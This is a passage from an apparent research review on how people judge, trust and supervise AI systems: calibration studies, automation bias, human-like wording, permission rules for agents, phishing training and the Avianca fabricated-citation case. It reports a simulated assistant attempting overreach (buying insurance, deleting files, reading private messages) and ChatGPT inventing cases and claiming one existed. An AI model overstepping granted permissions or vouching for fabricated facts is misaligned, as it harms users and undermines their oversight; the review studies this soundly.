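The study found a similar reversal among eight real models. Its score is higher when people expect success where a model is right and failure where it is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored best for a user who hands over any question they think the model has at least a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the user instead requires a 99% chance, because mistakes would do serious harm, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 then scored worst, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored best, with 0.392. Vafa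 and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. For example, the largest Llama-2 model correctly tracked footballers as they swapped positions, then failed an almost identical problem.

The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the scores imply that people expected success on roughly 61% to 63% of the questions a model got wrong, for each of the eight models. At the 90% threshold, GPT-4 was still ahead. The scores came from BERT's predictions of what people would believe, and nobody in the study actually delegated work to a model. The models are now several generations old, so their ranking is of historical interest, though the way people generalise may have changed less.

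### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

A person who fails an easy sum probably can't do a hard one, and people may judge AI in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 beat the average person on these problems (82% correct against 67%), but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each one. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, although their expectations fell only about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

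A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions, extended this to real choices. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but a person might make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real Dewey answers like these, which parents had rated as equally useless, and showed 905 current or expecting parents one kind or the other. Afterward, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. The stranger mistakes also reduced trust more.

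The researchers assigned the mistakes at random, so this is good evidence that how people interpret a failure affects whether they use a system. The evidence about later use is weaker because the numbers are small. About 6 people (1.3%) in the group that saw strange mistakes went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the harm in this case was unnecessary distrust.

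Studies of other systems disagree about how much strange mistakes matter. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated software meant to spot people near railway tracks. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible and about 12 more when a human would have seen the person easily, so the mistake itself affected ratings more than its strangeness did.

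In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce what people will pay to use an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks do. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's opinion of how useful AI was by more, but this had no clear effect on their bids.

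The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. A person who cares only about average winnings should bid up to 45 cents when expecting a 90% chance of success and up to 25 cents when expecting 50%. The two groups' bids differed by 6 cents rather than 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may partly explain the weak response.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured directly how slowly people revise their expectations. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and reported after each answer how likely the next one was to be right. The researchers compared each revision with the one that probability theory requires:

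revision = (result − expected accuracy) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held the starting belief. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 60%, held as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate by 60 ÷ (9 + 1) = 6 points. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or about 3 points in this example.

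Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more optimistic started the following one about 3 points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because a system's record on one task is often some evidence about another. In this experiment, that record was a poor guide, since the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The earlier study *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A recruiter who has read ten good CV summaries from an assistant may therefore trust the scores it gives CVs without checking any.

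The odds that participants let the assistant answer for them were about 17% to 20% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher. The researchers didn't assign these estimates at random, so other differences between people could explain part of the relationship, although it remained after the researchers accounted for general trust in automation.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

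The participants in these experiments found out whether each answer was right, but someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question usually has only the wording of the reply to judge it by. Most products don't display the probability that the model's software gives each possible answer.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' confidence. In the main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had received more confidence. Guessing at random would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, while readers of the ordinary explanations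 were more confident in the right answer in only 59% to 60%.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who were used to easier questions would have looked overconfident even if their everyday trust was reasonable. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

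Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure". The researchers therefore simulated a product that matches its wording to the probability the model gave its answer, by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. Readers' confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely.

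Although matching the wording to the probability gave participants better-informed confidence, it didn't lead them to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had no expert knowledge or other source to consult, so even those who correctly doubted an answer had no better one to replace it with. At work, the same doubt could prompt someone to look the answer up, but this experiment couldn't show that. The models it used (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old.

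People can misjudge their own work with AI as well. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants had to consult ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than an earlier group who worked without AI. But they overestimated how well they had done, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. A supervisor who asks such a person whether the work is sound is likely to get an overconfident answer.

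### Human-like wording

Critics often blame misunderstandings of AI on the words journalists and companies use, such as "hallucination", which may suggest that a model has experiences and perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the assumption behind this criticism, that people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms.

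The researchers took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. They edited each article into two versions with the same content, changing verbs associated with people and sentences that presented the AI system as the one acting. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The participants, US adults without a background in computer science, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses.

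The questions produced 13 measures covering five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-like and neutral wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of a difference on one measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, but one weak result is unsurprising with so many comparisons.

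As a check that a single session could change people's views, 97 of the 815 participants read articles about the dangers of AI instead of the edited texts. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also trusted safety testing less, and the data fitted that change about 37 times better than no change. Even these articles didn't clearly change opinions about losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change in views on the responsibility of users and developers or on AI replacing workers.

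The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks, since people may have answered differently after the reading partly because the questions were different. The researchers asked the two sets of questions in the same order for everyone and had no comparison group for the danger articles in this analysis. The comparison between human-like and neutral wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions.

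The experiment is fairly strong evidence that human-like wording doesn't quickly change people's general opinions of AI. Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on judgements of AI products. But the study doesn't settle whether "hallucination" misleads people, because it didn't test that word separately and none of its questions covered when a model is likely to say something false or whether the reader would check. A reader might think a hallucination is a rare breakdown, when it is often a guess the model produces the same way as its other answers, and still give the same responses about jobs and responsibility.

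One reading session also can't undo or reproduce years of exposure to human-like descriptions of AI. About 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot and had presumably seen such descriptions many times, so half an hour of neutral wording may be too little to change their existing view of AI. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, and that an effect too small for their study to detect could still matter across a whole population.

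A product's design may influence people more than the wording of an article. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly gave mathematics problems to either a human or an AI system and saw whether the answer was right. Humans got 78% right on an easier set of problems and 23% on a harder set, while the AI system got 66% right on both, so the best policy was to use AI only for the harder set. Some participants used an AI system that had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice, while others used a plain "black box".

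After 60 rounds, 34% of the people with the human-like version gave AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% of the others. Only 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% of the others. Giving AI both sets would lead to about 1.2 fewer correct answers in 20 than the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had chosen the success rates to make this mistake as likely as possible, so it may be less common elsewhere. They also changed the name, the display and the wording together, so the wording alone may have had no effect.

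*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions capable of real connection. The companion video changed which mental capacities people thought the models had. Unlike Hou's articles, which were edited to change the verbs, this video made a new, explicit claim about what the models were.

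### Metaphors and support for policy

Metaphors can also affect how people judge a system after using it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) described a travel-planning assistant to people with metaphors that suggested different levels of warmth and competence, and found that the metaphors influenced their evaluations of it. A human secretly played the assistant, so AI failures can't explain the differences.

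*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, shows the clearest effect of a metaphor on policy preferences. In a nationally representative survey, some people read a text presenting AI as a "Pandora's box" and others read one presenting it as "social progress". The second group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect on their own, though they altered the effect of the texts.

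This doesn't contradict Hou's result, because a text about Pandora's box presents AI as a source of irreversible harm, while a text that says a model "thinks" leaves readers to decide whether that is good or bad. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, changed policy views without a metaphor by giving 2,142 people in the United States positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. These experiments suggest that people respond mainly to whether a text presents AI as helpful or harmful.

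Some organisations already choose metaphors to influence policy. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends saying that AI "acts like an amplifier" for bias in its data. The methods supplement to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the tests behind such advice. In three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, most participants read a short message about AI and then answered questions about how it works and which policies they supported.

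The analysis compared each message with a control group that had read nothing. The amplifier message also defined AI and explained that it can increase bias, so a difference from the control group could come from that information rather than the metaphor. A fairer test would give the control group the same explanation in plain words, as Hou's neutral articles did.

Experiments on policy can also vary the policies instead of people's beliefs. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that prioritized safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than ones that prioritized innovation, and the preference was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable. The researchers measured those beliefs but didn't change them, so the beliefs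 may not have caused the stronger preference. The proposals also left out specific safeguards, such as filters, permissions or limits on releasing model weights, so the results don't show which protections people would choose.

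## Experiments on approving AI actions and on training the people who do it

Yan had people supervise a simulated AI agent under actual safeguards, rather than just pick a policy in a survey. Some of them wrote the rules themselves. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each followed an assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

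Yan compared three designs. In the first, people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions beforehand, and people decided only on the ten it hadn't cleared, which included all seven overreach actions. In the third, before the day began, people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

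| | Approved every action | Model reviewed actions first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons.

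The rules did little because they mostly put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule protects someone only as often as they then say no:

share blocked = share under "never" + share under "ask" × share of requests denied

The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 (13%). Their "ask" rules covered 199 (81%), and they denied 66 of those (33%), which brought the total blocked to 97, or about 40%. If they had denied 60% of these requests, as the people who decided on every action did, the same rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than deciding on every action did. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, a person had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through only 15.

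Choosing "ask" was still reasonable for someone who didn't know what would happen that day. A "never" rule in all four categories would have stopped every overreach action, but also six of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. Private information was the only category where a "never" rule would have blocked no necessary actions. It would have stopped two overreach actions there, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

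### Whether the rules gave people false confidence

One explanation is that people assumed having a rule protected them and so paid less attention when a request appeared. The experiment doesn't show this, because Yan didn't measure what participants believed their rules would do. Participants rated how much in control they felt, and the ratings were high under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. If writing rules had made people feel unusually safe, the rule-writers might have reported more control than the others, but one question put to about 35 people per group could miss a modest difference.

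The designs also differed in ways other than who wrote the rules. People who approved everything saw the overreach alongside many ordinary requests, which may have made it stand out. People with model review knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure, so a request was a sign of doubt. Someone who has chosen "ask" may instead take a request as evidence that the system is working as intended. An experiment to test whether writing a rule changes how people respond would have to show everyone the same requests and vary only whether they or someone else had written the rule.

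The rule-writers' approval rate was higher partly because some people who would probably have refused requests never received them. For example, a participant with a "never" rule for private information received no requests to read messages. This can't explain the whole difference, because the rule-writers would have approved 133 of 245 overreach actions (54%) even if every action that didn't lead to a request counted as a refusal. The people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gap in blocking was larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

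It is harder to say how many of the approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a person who sees an offer of travel insurance and says yes has then authorised it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, whichever design they used. Excluding that call, the approval rates were 32% for the people who had to approve every action and 61% for the rule-writers, so the call doesn't explain the difference. Participants' answers to questions before the simulated day provide better evidence of inconsistency. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said the assistant should never take a certain action and later received a request for it. They approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and no real money or messages were involved.

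### Finding errors in finished work

Yan's participants could see each overreach action described in plain words, but a supervisor often has to find an error that nothing has flagged. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it failed an automatic check with a comment explaining the problem, and on two it contained a defect that the check missed.

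The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Even so, participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers didn't ask whether participants had forgotten the warning, thought their own checking was enough, or lacked the skill to find the defect.

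Programming skill probably affected how many hidden defects people fixed. The six beginners fixed 17% of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that skill at the task helps a supervisor more than familiarity with the tool, though the beginner and advanced groups were tiny and the researchers couldn't assign people to skill levels.

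Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed it and 3.49 when they missed it. Someone signing off on an agent's work might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer how they checked it than by asking whether they think it is right. Participants also took longer when they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but they must have spent part of that time on the repair.

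A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after a task that had failed its check, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In earlier interviews for the same study, one person said that an AI citing a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". If the effect fades after one good result, supervisors can't rely on the memory of an agent's failure to keep them alert.

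### Automation bias and biased advice

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of an automated system's output. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. A person who approves a bad recommendation doesn't necessarily show automation bias, because they might have made the same choice alone. To detect automation bias, researchers need a comparison group that decides without the system.

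The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals in human resources and banking, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. These people became the applicants for imaginary jobs and loans. The 1,411 professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

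About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

Professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

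The biased advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. So a reviewer can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small shifts in many decisions add up. An employer that monitored only how often its staff overrode the AI would see frequent overrides and might miss the discrimination.

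The warning about the generic system didn't make people less likely to follow it. This doesn't prove that they misunderstood or forgot the warning, because some may have understood the bias and put the company's interests first. They had a financial reason to follow a system that predicted performance, and the generic system was somewhat more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build it (about 92% compared with 85%). In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, since removing gender from the system's inputs changed the outcome more than telling reviewers it was there.

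Other studies found that people take on a system's errors. In a University of Washington study, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to mirror the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that explaining an AI's decisions doesn't by itself reduce over-reliance.

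Human review sometimes works. The same magazine article mentions drivers who took over from self-driving cars in danger and child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents working together outperformed agents alone. People can supply information the agent lacks about what they want, which helps even if they are poor at spotting hidden errors.

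Most experiments also use artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out in a review of the field. A developer who will have to maintain an agent's code for years has more reason to read it than a laboratory volunteer does, but also more reasons to hurry. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped an agent's written reasoning because reading it took too long, and one complained of becoming "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

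### Phishing training in a hospital

Training is an obvious remedy if people supervise AI badly. Employers have far more experience training staff to spot phishing than to supervise AI, and they can measure the result by sending a fake phishing email and counting how many people click. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested training this way with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023.

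The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month. Employees who clicked the link saw only an error page if they were in the control group, and a lesson about phishing if they were in one of the other four. The lesson was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which clicked about 14% of the time. The effect was probably real, since a statistical model estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. But click rates depended far more on the email. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 30.8% clicked on a message about a change in vacation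 policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The small effect, 1.7 points, measures the programme as busy employees used it, and an attentive person might still learn something from the lesson. Only people who clicked received a lesson, typically about a tenth of staff in a given month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The 1.7-point figure is still the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to buy such a programme.

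People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished the reading-only page showed no such benefit. But the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, and fewer people finished it, so those who did may have been unusually careful. To settle this, a trial would have to get randomly chosen employees to finish the lesson.

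The hospital also required everyone to take a longer security course once a year. How recently someone had taken it was unrelated to whether they clicked. Because there was no untrained group to compare against, this result can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone shared.

Ho and colleagues describe two earlier trials by Lain and colleagues with similarly discouraging results. In the first, which ran for 15 months at a large company, trained employees clicked on phishing links more often than untrained ones. In the second, training slightly reduced clicking, but no more than did an email warning of consequences for anyone who failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists rather than from learning how to recognise it. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also reports that training was ineffective in a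 large-scale reproduction of earlier work.

### Changing what people think the risk is

Phishing lessons mostly teach people to recognise warning signs and don't necessarily change their idea of who attacks and why. In the research agenda mentioned earlier, Wash and Rader proposed shaping those ideas directly, but their proposal isn't evidence that the approach works.

A later field study tested a modest version of this approach, in which the advice explains what could go wrong if the user ignores it. In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh gave 51 people a chatbot for security questions from their everyday computer use. For half of them, the software added an instruction to each question, asking the chatbot to keep in mind that the user wasn't a technical expert and to explain the risks of not following its advice. Each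 evening, participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Those with the added instruction reported following 51% of the answers, compared with 40% for those without it.

This difference is larger than the one the hospital found, and it involves advice that people had just asked for. But participants reported their own behavior, and with about a thousand answers from 51 people, a few unusually diligent participants could have influenced the result. The instruction also combined requests for simpler language and an explanation of risk, so the simpler language may have helped as much as the explanation. Duesterwald and colleagues compared what people did, which doesn't establish that the answers changed anyone's mental model.

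### AI literacy

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. People who don't know how a model's answers can be wrong can't decide sensibly when to rely on them, and benchmark scores mean little to most users. The paper suggests giving people plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, to correct the guesses they make from one answer to the next.

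People who score higher on AI literacy don't necessarily make better choices about using AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model going through training later scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations, so knowing more about training seems to have had little further effect on trust. Neither measure shows whether a person would check an AI's answer.

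Studies of lessons on using AI have found mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint that found no reduction in over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations after a short lesson. These results can both be true, because a student can learn to ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer.

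The clearest success comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), an experiment in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

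In one of the two studies behind this figure, participants directed a $100 donation to one of two organisations on opposite sides of a housing debate. The researchers averaged this choice with answers to four questions about attitudes, so the published result doesn't show how much the warning affected the donation. The absolute effect was also modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of AI in general. In the second study, participants who were also told which way the chatbot would argue resisted it no better than those who read only the general warning. This fits the phishing results, where a reminder did about as well as a lesson. But every chatbot in the experiment was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned people would also resist accurate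 information from an honest one. Participants also read the warning just before they needed it, and the effect may not last.

### Education and safer design

After their trial, Ho and colleagues recommend spending money on technical protection instead of training. A password manager can fill in a password only on the website it belongs to, so if an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the hospital's login page, the software leaves the password box empty. This protects employees even if they notice nothing wrong, unless they copy the password in by hand. A physical security key gives similar protection. Neither prevents some other kinds of phishing, such as an attachment that installs malicious software.

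For AI agents, the equivalent is to remove powers that a task doesn't need, as with the privilege limits described earlier. In Yan's experiment, an assistant with no access to bank records or private messages would have done every necessary task and couldn't have taken two of the seven overreach actions, whatever the user believed or approved. Yan also suggests a short delay before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them, and narrower rules that let the assistant message a familiar recipient but require it to ask before messaging a new one. The experiment didn't test either idea. A delay is a weaker safeguard than removing access because it helps only if the user is watching.

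Safer designs have drawbacks too. A broad ban stops useful work, as a "never" rule on spending would have stopped the airport ride. Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools by their likely consequences and then simulated "never" rules. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user cut the share of missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%, and the user could still approve a harmful action. The test used ordinary tool descriptions, so misleading ones written by an attacker might get past the rules more often.

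Design is therefore the better place to start where an action is easy to identify and hard to undo, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. It protects people who are tired, rushed or mistaken, and the trials give little reason to expect training to make most of them reliably attentive. Training can help more where software can't tell a good result from a bad one. For example, a permission rule can't detect that a chatbot's argument about housing is one-sided or that a program fails to meet an unstated requirement. The evidence favours short warnings at the moment of use over annual courses. It also favours skill in the work itself over general familiarity with AI, though that finding is based on only 36 people.

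These studies don't compare educating people with changing the software's design on the same task. To do so, researchers could teach a random half of participants how an agent fails, give a random half of each group an agent with restricted powers, and record participants' beliefs and the harmful actions that went through. The results would show whether understanding how the agent fails still matters once the software has removed the worst options.

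Restricting an agent also relies on beliefs about how AI fails, because somebody has to decide what to restrict. A manager who thinks an agent with read-only access is harmless may leave it connected to private files, and that mistake then affects every employee. The trials taught ordinary users and hospital staff, but a correct understanding of AI failures may matter most for the people who choose default settings.

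## Incidents in which users trusted an AI system on a false assumption

In the experiments, researchers chose the errors, and a participant who approved a bad action lost very little. Incidents outside the laboratory have real consequences, but most reports describe only what the system did, not what the user expected. A few cases are better documented because the user testified in court or posted an account at the time. In these cases we can partly check whether a false belief led to the damaging choice, or whether the person was rushed, careless or relying on a colleague.

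### A lawyer's "super search engine"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had brought it too late. His lawyers replied on 1 March with a brief citing decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. At least six of those decisions did not exist. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge (Castel, 2023) explained how they got into the brief.

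Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had about 30 years' experience, by his own account only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and knew about from press reports and his family. He testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Someone using a search engine would expect a request for more cases to bring up the next page of results, but a language model can respond by writing more text that looks like cases.

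Schwartz also relied on this belief to explain the first warning, which came on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding them somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. Someone who thinks a language model looks things up in a database would reason this way, since a search engine can return an obscure document but not one that nobody wrote.

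Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have checked the cases by entering their citations and reading the decisions. He looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, couldn't find it and relied on it anyway. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the March brief or before a second filing in April. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. The text for *Varghese* starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking.

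Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of whether he had trusted ChatGPT to check its own work or was testing it. In May he presented the reply as an assurance that had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

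Judge Castel also rejected Schwartz's claim that he had believed the cases were real until May. By the April filing, Schwartz had read Avianca's objection, understood that the court couldn't find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself. Castel found that he had consciously avoided learning the truth. The search-engine belief therefore explains the March brief much better than it explains the April filing. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

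The second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, made a different mistake. He signed the brief because his colleague Schwartz could not practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't open any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. The court's findings don't suggest that LoDuca held any particular belief about ChatGPT. Knowing how language models work would have made no difference unless he also knew that Schwartz had used one.

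### Whether later lawyers were mistaken

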